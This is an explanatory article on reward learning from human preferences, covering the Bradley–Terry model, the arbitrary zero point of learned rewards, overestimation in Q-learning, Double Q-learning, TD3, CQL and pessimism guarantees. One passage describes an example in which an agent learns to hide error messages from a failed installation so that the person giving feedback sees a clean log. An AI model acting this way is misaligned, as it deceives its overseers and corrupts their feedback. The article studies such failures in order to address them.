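# Conservative and optimistic reward learning from preferences

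## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what it means to overestimate

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. A programmer can write down the reward for a board game, such as one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody has a good formula for rewarding an agent that scrambles an egg, and an agent trained on a rough one may get a high score without making scrambled eggs. Reward learning from preferences does not require a hand-written formula. People compare two examples of behaviour and pick the one they prefer, an algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent trains on the fitted function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017)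 showed that this works with deep neural networks, and AI companies have since used versions of it, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to fine-tune chatbots.

The fitted function, or reward model, will be wrong in places, rating some behaviours too high or too low. These errors aren't equally harmful, because training pushes the agent towards highly rated behaviours. Some researchers therefore bias the reward model on purpose where the data leave the reward uncertain. A conservative (or pessimistic) model errs low there, and an optimistic one errs high. "Conservative reward learning" is not the settled name of any one method, however. The phrase "too high" is also less clear than it looks, because comparisons between behaviours don't set a zero point for the reward.

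### From choices to numbers

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that an agent or a human demonstrator produces. A segment is a contiguous part of a trajectory, and the return of either is the sum of its rewards. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people watched pairs of segments as video clips of one to two seconds. They could prefer one clip, call the pair a tie, or say they couldn't compare the two, which excluded the pair from the data.

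Turning these choices into rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Under it, the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B is the logistic function of the difference in their returns:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the steps of A. Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

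To fit the reward model, the algorithm looks up the probability that the current model gives to each choice a person actually made, takes the logarithm, adds these up and reverses the sign:

loss = −Σ [ μ log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P(B ≻ A) ]

Here μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ for a tie. If the person chose A, a model that rates the two segments equally has a loss of 0.69, a model that puts A three points ahead has a loss of 0.05, and a model that puts A three points behind has a loss of 3.05. Minimising the total loss trains the model to assign higher returns to preferred segments than to rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss depends only on these differences, which matters for what follows.

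The method benefits when people are inconsistent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise carry information about the size of reward differences, while comparisons from a perfectly consistent judge carry only their order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why order may not be enough. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of a loss of 10 and a win. The gamble is better on average than the safe action if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, a consistent judge ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. A noisy judge occasionally picks the safe outcome over the win, and how often depends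 on what the win is worth.

In principle, then, how often the judge slips reveals how much the win is worth. But under the formula above, the judge slips about once in 8,000 comparisons when the win is worth 9 and once in 60,000 when it is worth 11, and no realistic dataset will separate these rates. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which would hide the difference completely. The proofs concern infinite data, and with finite data a reward model estimates large gaps poorly unless the comparisons also include outcomes that lie in between.

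There are also reasons to doubt the Bradley–Terry assumption itself. Knox and colleagues think people rarely judge a clip by the rewards inside it. For example, suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and another shows a car escaping such a crash with a scrape. Most people would prefer the second, even though the first contains no penalty yet. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best available decisions, and this predicted a set of real human preferences better than summed rewards did. More fundamentally, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that a single score per item can reproduce the comparisons exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle (A against B, B against C, C against A), and that judges' uneven attention generally breaks this condition. Practitioners fit the model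 anyway, and it seems fair to treat it as a rough approximation that has worked well enough.

### The loop

The reward model is usually fitted more than once. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the standard procedure as four repeating phases. The current policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions, at first a random one) produces trajectories. A labeller, human or simulated, compares pairs of segments from them. The algorithm refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Ordinary reinforcement learning then improves the policy against the new reward model. Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel. On a set of simulated robot tasks, their agents performed nearly as well with 700 human comparisons per task as agents trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged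 robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function.

They estimated the reward by averaging an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons. Where the networks disagreed about a pair, the data had presumably not settled the reward, so the algorithm sent that pair to the human. The authors called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse. Ensemble disagreement has since become a common proxy for uncertainty.

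In a test that bears on the direction of errors, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. This is close to offline learning, whereas in online learning new behaviour and new feedback keep coming in. Performance was poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely. The early comparisons came from a policy that played quite differently from the later one, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Researchers describe such data as having poor coverage of the later policy, meaning that they represent its behaviour badly.

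Chatbot training usually treats the user's prompt as the state and the entire response as one action, so each segment has length one (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*).

### What comparisons leave open

Adding a constant c to a reward model's output at every step raises the total reward of every 20-step segment by 20c. The differences between these segments stay the same, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same probabilities as before. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore fit the original and shifted rewards equally well, no matter how many are collected. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result of Skalse and colleagues that even complete knowledge of the choice probabilities between whole trajectories determines their returns only up to an additive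 constant.

This ambiguity arises because the compared segments have equal lengths. Skalse and colleagues also show that if people could compare segments of any length, including a single step against nothing at all, their noisy choices would determine the reward of every possible step, including the zero point of the reward scale. Practical datasets seldom contain such pairs, and it's not obvious how a person would interpret a choice between a step and nothing.

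Whether the constant matters depends on the task. If every trajectory from a given state has the same length, the shift adds the same amount to each of them and the best policy stays the best. If the agent's choices affect how long an episode lasts, the shift rewards or punishes length. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, give a small example from a gridworld, a toy environment of square cells. An agent must reach a goal, and a box stands in the way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, from which nothing can retrieve it, and a longer route leaves the box recoverable. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible side effect and 0 otherwise. Now subtract 1 from the reward of every step:

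| Route | Steps | Return under the original reward | Return after subtracting 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: box ends up in the corner | 5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Safe: box stays recoverable | 7 | +1 | 1 − 7 = −6 |

The agent takes the safe route under the original reward but the unsafe route under the shifted one. The person wants the safe route, even though their comparisons fit both rewards equally well. The safe route takes two more steps, so any shift below −½ per step reverses the choice. Shifting the reward upward causes a different failure. Knox and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the exit. If the reward were +1 instead, the best policy would be never to leave.

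Engineers have several ways of handling this ambiguity, none entirely satisfying. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero, since the comparisons did not determine the mean. They also removed variable-length episodes, mainly because the time at which an episode ends reveals information about the task, but this change also makes a constant shift in the rewards harmless. Frye and Feige object that choosing a mean does not really resolve the ambiguity, because the choice itself can determine what the agent does. Tuning the mean by trial and error would have to be repeated for each task, and some of the trials would be unsafe. Frye and Feige's method skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preferences.

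Knox and colleagues tried a lighter fix in the 2023 paper. They included steps after the end of an episode in the data and set the reward for those steps to zero, which gives the learned rewards a fixed reference point. This moved the learned values towards the right level but not all the way, and they warn that an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending the episode often remains. A constant shift in reward also changes how an agent's initial value estimates compare with the rewards it receives, which affects learning even when the best policy stays the same.

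Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect a chatbot that picks among answers to that prompt. It matters when a developer uses the scores to choose across prompts, for instance to filter training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, subtracted from each score the average score of reference responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but for all six of the main reward models they tested, human raters found the new top 30% of responses less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The offsets in those models therefore carried some useful information, even though a Bradley–Terry loss doesn't train for it.

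### Too high compared with what?

If the zero point is arbitrary, then "this reward model rates the trajectory 3 points too high" means nothing until someone says what the 3 points are measured from. Lang and colleagues offer definitions that come close to what is needed. Write G(τ) for the true return of a trajectory τ and Ĝ(τ) for its estimated return. The overestimation error is the amount by which Ĝ(τ) exceeds G(τ), or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error is the same thing the other way round:

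E⁺(τ) = max(0, Ĝ(τ) − G(τ))

E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − Ĝ(τ))

The paper averages each error over the trajectories a policy produces and compares the result with the average under a reference policy. There, Ĝ is the return that a person with a partial view of events would expect, but the same formulas apply to the return under a learned reward.

They do presuppose that Ĝ and G share a zero, which a reward model trained on comparisons cannot guarantee. The repair is to bring the reference in earlier and measure both returns from it:

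error(τ) = [Ĝ(τ) − Ĝ(ref)] − [G(τ) − G(ref)]

Here "ref" is a fixed reference behaviour, such as the policy that produced the data, and we average its return if that varies. A positive error is overestimation and a negative one is underestimation. A constant added to every return now cancels. A constant added at every step cancels only if the trajectory and the reference have the same length, which is also the only case where it is harmless.

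Lowering rewards does not make a reward model conservative in any useful sense. In the gridworld, the shift lowered every reward, yet the shifted reward overestimates the unsafe route, which is exactly the behaviour the person wanted to rule out. With the safe route as the reference, the unsafe route is truly worth 1 point less but scores 1 point more under the shifted reward, so the shifted reward overestimates it by 2.

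People use "optimism" to mean at least three different things in this area, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments. One is a reward that is too high everywhere by the same constant. This is the shift described earlier, which doesn't matter if all episodes have the same length but otherwise adds a bonus for prolonging them.

A learned reward can also be too high only in regions where the data are thin. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the comparisons underdetermine the reward outside the data's coverage, so the model's values there come from how the network happens to extrapolate. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't remove this error, because the reference behaviour is well covered by the data and the overrated behaviour isn't. Training then tends to push the agent towards the overrated region. If true performance falls while the agent's score on the model keeps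 rising, researchers call this overoptimisation.

The human giving feedback can also be too optimistic. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages of a failed installation, so that the person sees a clean log. If they think it unlikely that the agent hid a failure, they prefer the clean log to an honest error message, and the agent learns to hide errors. Here the reward model may fit the feedback perfectly, with no thin data anywhere, and still be wrong because the feedback is wrong. This problem calls for other remedies, such as modelling what the person could see. The dispute over conservative and optimistic reward models concerns the constant shift and the thin data.

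There are three positions on that dispute. The first is that a reward model should err low wherever the data leave it uncertain, because an agent that maximises the model's score will find whatever the model overrates. Some add that low rewards also protect against stagnation, in which training settles on behaviour clearly worse than the best the agent could reach and the learned reward gives the agent no incentive to change. The second is that the model should err high while people are still giving feedback. The agent then tries the behaviour the model overrates, people judge it, and the next round of fitting corrects the error, whereas behaviour the model underrates may never come up for comparison. The third is that the reward model should be as accurate as possible, without a bias in either direction, and that caution belongs in the policy or in the agent's estimates of future reward,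 for example as a penalty for straying far from behaviour that the data cover.

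## Overestimation in value-based reinforcement learning and what carries over to learned rewards

The idea that an agent will find actions that are scored too highly is older than reward learning from preferences. Researchers have studied it since at least 1993 in value-based reinforcement learning, where the environment supplies the true reward and the agent estimates how much of it each action will bring in the long run. This work explains where the overestimation comes from and how to reduce it. Some of its conclusions hold for reward models, but others depend on features that reward models lack.

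An action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead given weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, such as 0.99. A value-based algorithm estimates action values from experience, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

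### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each value has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. It falls below 0 only if all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand times. This effect is known as maximisation bias, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) illustrates it with the same kind of error. The bias grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two to 2.51 for a hundred.

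The general argument is short. Write q(a) for the true value of an action and Q(a) for an estimate that is right on average. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any particular action, including the action that is truly best. Its average is therefore at least the true value of the best action:

E[max Q(a)] ≥ max q(a)

The gap is widest when the actions are about equally good, and it nearly disappears when one action is better than the rest by much more than the errors.

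Overestimation can occur whatever causes the estimation errors, even without random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if all m actions are equally good, and the estimates are right on average across actions but have a mean squared error of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and a mean squared error of 1, that is at least a third of a point.

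They also fitted polynomials to exact, noise-free samples of the true values in a task where all ten actions were equally good in every state. The highest of the ten fitted curves lay above the true values almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but had larger errors between them, and the overestimation got worse. A reward model can similarly be accurate on the segments people have compared and unreliable elsewhere.

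### How the error spreads backward

Q-learning, a standard value-based algorithm from 1989, adjusts Q(s, a) towards a target after each step:

Y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The target uses the algorithm's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. This lets the agent learn from a single step without waiting for the episode to end. But the maximum makes the target too high on average, and the update copies the excess into Q(s, a). When the algorithm later updates the state before s, it takes a maximum over values that already contain this excess, which adds more.

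As a rough illustration, in a chain of states with ten actions each, where all true values are 0 and each action's estimate picks up an independent standard normal error, the highest estimate in the last state is 1.54 too high on average. With γ = 0.99, this average error grows to 1.54 + 0.99 × 1.54 = 3.06 one state earlier and to 14.7 in the tenth state from the end. The overestimation is usually smaller in real training, because repeated updates average out some of the noise. But Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, warn that the accumulated error can give arbitrarily bad states a high value.

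Overestimating every value by the same amount would be harmless, because the agent would rank its actions as before. In practice the excess varies, so bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better than others. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured overestimation on Atari video games in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network. DQN's value estimates ended up well above the returns its policies earned. In two games with extreme overestimation, the agent's scores fell at about the time the overestimation began.

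### Choosing with one estimate, scoring with another

The bias arises because the same errors affect both which action is chosen and its estimated value. With two independent sets of estimates, an algorithm can choose the action using one set and take its value from the other. In the example with ten equal actions, the chosen action's score in the second set averages 0, because the errors in that set did not affect the choice.

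Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, turns this into an algorithm. It keeps two value functions, Q₁ and Q₂, and after each step it picks one of them at random to update. If it picks Q₁, it finds the action a* with the highest Q₁ in the next state and then uses Q₂ to value that action:

Y₁ = r + γ Q₂(s′, a*)

If it picks Q₂, the roles reverse. The method can underestimate when the actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 0, and the errors are again standard normal. The first set of estimates ranks the worse action higher 24% of the time, so the second set's estimate for the chosen action averages 0.76, below the best action's true value of 1.

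DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, the target network, to stabilise training. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy as the second value function, so that the current network chooses the action and the copy evaluates it. The resulting algorithm, Double DQN, produced more accurate values and much higher scores on several games. However, the copy is not independent of the current network, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games.

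Nagarajan and colleagues trained two value functions on top of shared network layers, with each learning from the other's estimates. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved performance in 47. When they made the two functions more independent by using entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN on a standard aggregate score fell from 31% to 23%. Also giving each network its own data lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed performance in the 11 games they tested. Removing bias evidently explains only part of how well these algorithms perform, since making the estimates more independent also affects how well the networks learn.

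### Taking the lower of two estimates

A robot that can set a joint to any angle has infinitely many actions, so it can't compare them one by one. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, to choose actions, and another, the critic, to estimate their values. Training adjusts the actor in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. This method takes no explicit maximum, but Fujimoto and colleagues proved that under some basic assumptions the values are still too high, because the actor moves towards the critic's positive errors. The Double DQN remedy helped little in their tests because the actor changed so slowly that the current critic and its older copy were almost the same.

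Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and builds the target from the lower estimate:

Y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Both critics learn from this one target, and a′ is the actor's choice in the next state (TD3 also adds a little noise to it). Despite the family resemblance, this is a different method from Double Q-learning, as Nagarajan and colleagues point out, because the critics share their data, their target and the action they evaluate. The arithmetic below shows the effect of the minimum in the two simple examples, assuming independent standard normal errors:

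| How the algorithm scores the best-looking action | Average score: ten actions worth 0 | Average score: two actions worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| By the same estimates that chose it (Q-learning) | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| By a second set of estimates (Double Q-learning) | 0 | 0.76 |
| By the lower of the two scores (as in TD3) | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| *Correct value* | *0* | *1* |

Fujimoto and colleagues knew that taking the minimum can underestimate values, but considered this far preferable to overestimation. The policy avoids actions with low estimates, so these estimates don't spread through the targets as high ones do. They also noted that the method has the useful side effect of favouring states whose values it can estimate reliably, because the smaller of two estimates tends to be lower when the estimates are noisier. This resembles the caution of a conservative reward model.

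*Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a variant of TD3 meant to moderate the effect. Its target mixes the minimum of the two critics with their average.

### Penalising actions outside the data

Overestimation is worse in offline learning. An online agent that overestimates an action's value will try it, receive a lower reward than it predicted and reduce its estimate. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it can't test its guesses about actions missing from the data. The policy still favors the actions with the highest estimates, and bootstrapping carries those estimates into the values of states that the data do cover.

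Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. In its most common form the loss is:

loss = α ( E[log Σ exp Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a_data)] ) + ½ E[(Q(s, a_data) − Y)²]

The last term is the ordinary one, which moves the estimate for each action in the data towards its target. The first part of the penalty is the logarithm of a sum over all actions in a state. It is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it pushes down the highest estimates. The second part pushes up the estimates for actions that appear in the data. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty.

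Suppose a state has three actions. The data contain only the first, with an estimate of 2, and the untried actions have estimates of 1 and 5. The smooth maximum is 5.07, so the penalty is 3.07α. Gradient descent on the penalty lowers the estimate of 5 at a rate of 0.94α, raises the estimate of 2 at a rate of 0.95α, and barely changes the estimate of 1. These changes sum to zero, and adding a constant to all three estimates would leave the penalty unchanged. CQL therefore lowers unfamiliar actions relative to familiar ones. A conservative reward model also needs this kind of comparison with a reference.

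Kumar and colleagues proved that pushing down alone, with a large enough α, keeps estimates below the true value for every action in the states covered by the data. Adding the upward push makes the estimates less pessimistic but weakens the guarantee. The policy's estimated average value in each state stays below the true value, but estimates for individual actions that are common in the data may be too high. The α required for the guarantee falls as the dataset grows. In their experiments, CQL often learned policies with two to five times the return of earlier offline methods.

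The underestimation is not the same everywhere. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates it to the distance between the learned policy and the policy that produced the data. At a single state, and leaving aside approximation error, the relevant quantity is:

Σ (π(a) − π_data(a))² / π_data(a)

In a state with two actions where the learned policy always chooses the better one, the quantity is 1 if the data contain that action half the time and 9 if they contain it a tenth of the time. A good action is therefore penalized much more when it is rare in the data.

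In the same paper, CQL's performance on two simulated robots fell as the share of random data mixed with expert data rose. That fits the formula, although a smaller share of expert data might make any offline method do worse.

### When erring low does worse

*Balanced Q-learning* (Karimpanal, Le and colleagues, 2021) uses a tiny environment in which the mean reward of one set of actions determines which bias helps. An agent in state A can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left to state B. State B has eight actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward drawn uniformly from the range within 1 of the mean. The mean is +0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other. The agent should go left when the mean is +0.1 and right when it is −0.1, but the noise is large compared with the difference in expected reward.

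When the mean reward in B is −0.1, maximisation bias hurts Q-learning. One of the eight noisy actions in B usually looks good, so the agent keeps going left and recovers only after around 4,000 episodes. When the mean is +0.1, the same bias draws the agent towards the better choice, and Q-learning does well. Double Q-learning and a method that takes the minimum over eight value functions do relatively poorly in this case. An agent that underestimates B seldom goes there, so it collects few of the rewards that would raise its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues valued underestimation because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, which keeps those estimates from spreading, but this avoidance also makes them slow to improve.

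The remedy of Karimpanal and colleagues mixes the highest and lowest values of the next state:

Y = r + γ [β max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − β) min Q(s′, a′)]

The weight β starts at 1, as in ordinary Q-learning. It rises when targets are above the current estimates and falls when they are below. In the small environment, the method matched Q-learning when the mean was +0.1 and corrected its early mistake within a few hundred episodes when the mean was −0.1. It had the highest average score in seven of eight further tasks.

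Among the baselines, Double DQN scored lower than plain DQN on four of five simplified Atari games, the reverse of what van Hasselt and colleagues had found on several full games. Whether it is better to overestimate or underestimate seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on implementation details.

Q-learning's overestimation is still not a good exploration strategy. Deliberate optimism gives a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain, and the bonus shrinks as the agent gathers data. Van Hasselt and colleagues stress that maximisation bias appears after updates and can affect actions whose values seem certain. Overestimation helped in the small environment because the noisy option happened to be the better one.

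### What changes when the reward itself is learned

The selection effect carries over to reward models. Suppose a reward model's errors average zero across all the behaviours an agent could learn. Training selects for high scores, so the behaviour it finds tends to have a positive error, just like the highest of ten estimates. The overestimate grows as the search becomes more thorough. If the behaviours are equally good and their errors are independent and standard normal, the highest-scoring of a thousand is overrated by 3.24 on average. Similar behaviours usually share errors, so the real effect grows more slowly, but in the same direction.

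*Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides from 2025, gives a simple case. An engineer wants a robot to put a pencil case behind a notebook, trains a classifier on examples of success and failure, and uses its output as the reward. The agent learns to seek states that receive a high output, but these may simply be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The slides suggest adding the states that the agent visits to the failures and retraining the classifier. Some of these states may be real successes, but if each batch contains equal numbers of successes and supposed failures, successful states still get an output of at least 0.5. Like CQL, this method lowers the estimates for what the policy seeks out and raises them for trusted examples.

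Bootstrapping does not carry over to learned rewards, because the reward model learns from people's choices by supervised learning and its targets never include its own predictions for other segments. If the model overrates one segment, this doesn't raise the targets for the segments that lead up to it. The error can still spread to similar segments, because one network scores them all, but it cannot build up from state to state as it does in Q-learning. Half of the argument for preferring underestimated values therefore does not apply to reward models. Overestimated rewards are still dangerous, because optimizing the policy pushes it toward them.

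On the other hand, errors in the reward model are harder to correct than errors in the value function. If an online agent's value function overrates an action, the observed reward corrects it. But if the reward model overrates the action, the agent receives the same inflated score every time, and further training only fits the value function more closely to that score. The error lasts until people compare examples of such behaviour and the algorithm refits the reward model. While its reward model stays fixed, an agent can therefore be learning online from its environment but offline about what people want.

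Double Q-learning's idea is also somewhat less effective with learned rewards. A developer could split the comparisons in two, fit a reward model to each half, train the agent on one model and score it with the other. If the two models' errors are independent, the second score shows how much the first model overestimates. But the agent still learns from the first model's mistakes, and two networks that extrapolate in the same way will share errors, much as Double DQN's network does with its older copy.

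### How the two errors add

Many agents train a value function on a learned reward, so they have both problems. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a learned value function approximates the discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of the errors that each update leaves behind. Call the leftover error at step t δ_t. If the learned reward at that step is the true reward r_t plus an error e_t, their formula becomes:

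Q = E[ Σ γ^t (r_t + e_t − δ_t) ]

The error in the value estimate is the discounted sum of the reward errors plus a separate contribution from the value errors, so small reward errors can add up to a large one. With γ = 0.99, if a reward model overrates an unfamiliar behaviour by 0.1 per step relative to the reference behaviour, continuing it indefinitely looks 10 points better than it is, even if the value function adds no error of its own.

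TD3 and CQL were designed for errors in the value function. When CQL is applied to a learned reward, it guarantees only that the value estimate is below the policy's return under that reward, and this return may be well above the true one. In the example, an estimate 4 points below the learned return would still be 6 points too high. A stronger penalty could offset errors in both the value function and the reward, and some preference-based methods use conservative value estimates this way, but CQL's theorems don't specify how strong the penalty would have to be.

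Reducing the value error can even increase the reward model's contribution to overestimation. In the earlier example of ten equally good actions, suppose each action has an independent standard normal error from the reward model and another from the value function. The action that looks best is overrated by 2.18 on average, with 1.09 coming from each source. Without the value errors, the total falls to 1.54, all from the reward model. The noise in the value function had made the agent less likely to pick the actions that the reward model overrated most. In a real task, it would also make the agent miss some of the truly good actions, so this is hardly a reason to keep it.

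### Adding a constant to the reward

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, studied the effect of adding the same constant b to every reward. If the rewards never end, this raises every true value by b/(1 − γ) and leaves the best policy unchanged. With γ = 0.99, adding 8 to each reward raises every value by 800.

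A neural network's estimates, however, usually start near 0 whatever the reward. If a positive constant has raised the values by 800, starting at 0 is equivalent to starting at −800 under the original reward. The estimates for familiar actions rise towards their new values, while those for untried actions tend to stay low, so the agent keeps choosing familiar actions. With a negative constant, the estimates for familiar actions fall below the starting level, so untried actions look better by comparison and the agent explores.

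Raising every reward can make an agent more conservative, although it sounds optimistic, because untried actions whose estimates start at 0 then look worse than familiar ones. For example, suppose an agent makes one choice per episode between an action worth 0.5 and an action worth 1. Both estimates start at 0, and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. If it happens to try the worse action first, the estimate for that action rises above 0, and the agent never tries the other.

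If the programmer subtracts 2 from every reward, the worse action has a reward of −1.5 and the better one −1. Each try now lowers an estimate, so the agent switches between the actions until its estimate for the worse one falls below −1, and then settles on the better one. If the programmer adds 2 instead, the agent again keeps to the worse action, and it needs more tries of the better one to switch. Suppose the worse action's estimate has reached the correct value, the agent occasionally tries the better action at random, and each try closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the reward. The better action's estimate overtakes the worse one's after 7 tries under the original reward and after 18 under the raised one.

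The experiments of Sun and colleagues mostly fit this account. In offline tests on simulated robots, positive constants improved CQL and another offline method, while negative ones made learning worse. Most of these tests used +8, but one worked better with +1 and another with +50, and they have no theory for choosing the constant. Online, they trained three value networks with constants of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 and used one at a time to improve the policy. This method beat TD3 on all five robot tasks.

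Adding a negative constant to the reward also helped DQN in a set of goal-reaching exploration tasks. These results are harder to interpret if reaching the goal ends the episode, because a penalty at every step then also encourages the agent to finish early.

Adding such a constant doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, so two reward models can fit people's choices equally well even though one makes the agent cautious and the other makes it explore. Sun and colleagues did not test rewards learned from preferences, but their argument applies to any agent whose value estimates start near 0. Rescaling the learned rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, fixes the constant by convention. A developer who instead subtracted a constant from every learned reward as a precaution could make the agent explore more.

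The same confusion can affect exploration methods. Random network distillation gives an agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Nearly every state is unfamiliar at the start of training, so the bonus begins as a positive constant added to almost every reward. In tests by Sun and colleagues, adding this bonus to DQN made exploration worse than using no bonus. The method worked when they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never positive.

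## The case for reward models that err low

Suppose an agent could learn any of a hundred behaviours, ten of them worth 10 points and the rest worth nothing, and training favours the behaviour that the reward model rates highest. If the model rates one of the good behaviours 15 points too low, training settles on one of the other nine and the agent loses nothing. If it rates one of the worthless behaviours 15 points too high, training settles on that one and the agent loses 10 points. Underestimation could do the same damage only if it affected all ten good behaviours at once.

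When the dataset is fixed, nothing corrects a reward estimate that is too high or too low, but underrating a good behaviour does little harm as long as another good behaviour has a fair score. This is the reason for the advice to assume the worst about behaviour whose reward the data don't determine.

### One overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a general version of this asymmetry. Let f(x) be the true value of an option and f̂(x) its estimate. If x* is the best option and x̂ is the one with the highest estimate, then:

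f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x [ f̂(x) − f(x) ]

The minimum is small if at least one good option isn't underrated by much, but the maximum is small only if no option is overrated by much. In the example, underrating one good behaviour leaves both parts at zero, while overrating one worthless behaviour raises the second part to 15.

The asymmetry depends on how many behaviours each kind of error can do harm on. If only one of the hundred behaviours were good, underrating it by 15 points would also lose the agent 10 points. But an overestimate could do harm on any of the other ninety-nine, while an underestimate could do harm only on that one. Buckman and colleagues think most real tasks look like this, with many bad policies, few good ones, and too little data to evaluate more than a fraction of them. An agent that picks the policy with the highest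 estimate will probably pick one it overrates because the data covers it poorly. Since good policies are rare, that policy will probably be bad.

Their paper is about agents that observe the true reward and estimate long-run value from a fixed dataset, but the theorem covers any estimate that someone maximises, including a learned reward.

### What subtracting the uncertainty guarantees

Write J(π) for the average true return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average return under the reward model. Suppose that for every trajectory τ we have a number b(τ) at least as large as the model's error on it, in either direction, and let B(π) be the average of b over the trajectories that π produces. A conservative agent chooses the policy π_low that maximises Ĵ(π) − B(π). Its loss relative to the best policy π* has a limit, which follows in three steps:

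1. J(π_low) ≥ Ĵ(π_low) − B(π_low), because the estimate is within b of the truth.
2. Ĵ(π_low) − B(π_low) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − B(π*), because π_low maximises this quantity.
3. Ĵ(π*) − B(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2B(π*), because the estimate for the best policy is at most B(π*) too low.

Together they give:

J(π*) − J(π_low) ≤ 2B(π*)

Now let π_raw maximise the raw estimate Ĵ. Step 1 holds for it as before, but step 2 gives only Ĵ(π_raw) ≥ Ĵ(π*), so the uncertainty about the chosen policy stays in the result:

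J(π*) − J(π_raw) ≤ B(π*) + B(π_raw)

If B is 0.5 for the best policy and 20 for some strange policy that the raw estimate ranks highest, the limit is 1 with b subtracted and 20.5 without. Nobody knows before training which policy the raw estimate will rank highest, so a guarantee made then has to allow for the most uncertain policy. Subtracting b improves the worst case, but it doesn't always help, because the raw limit is lower if π_raw is better covered than π*.

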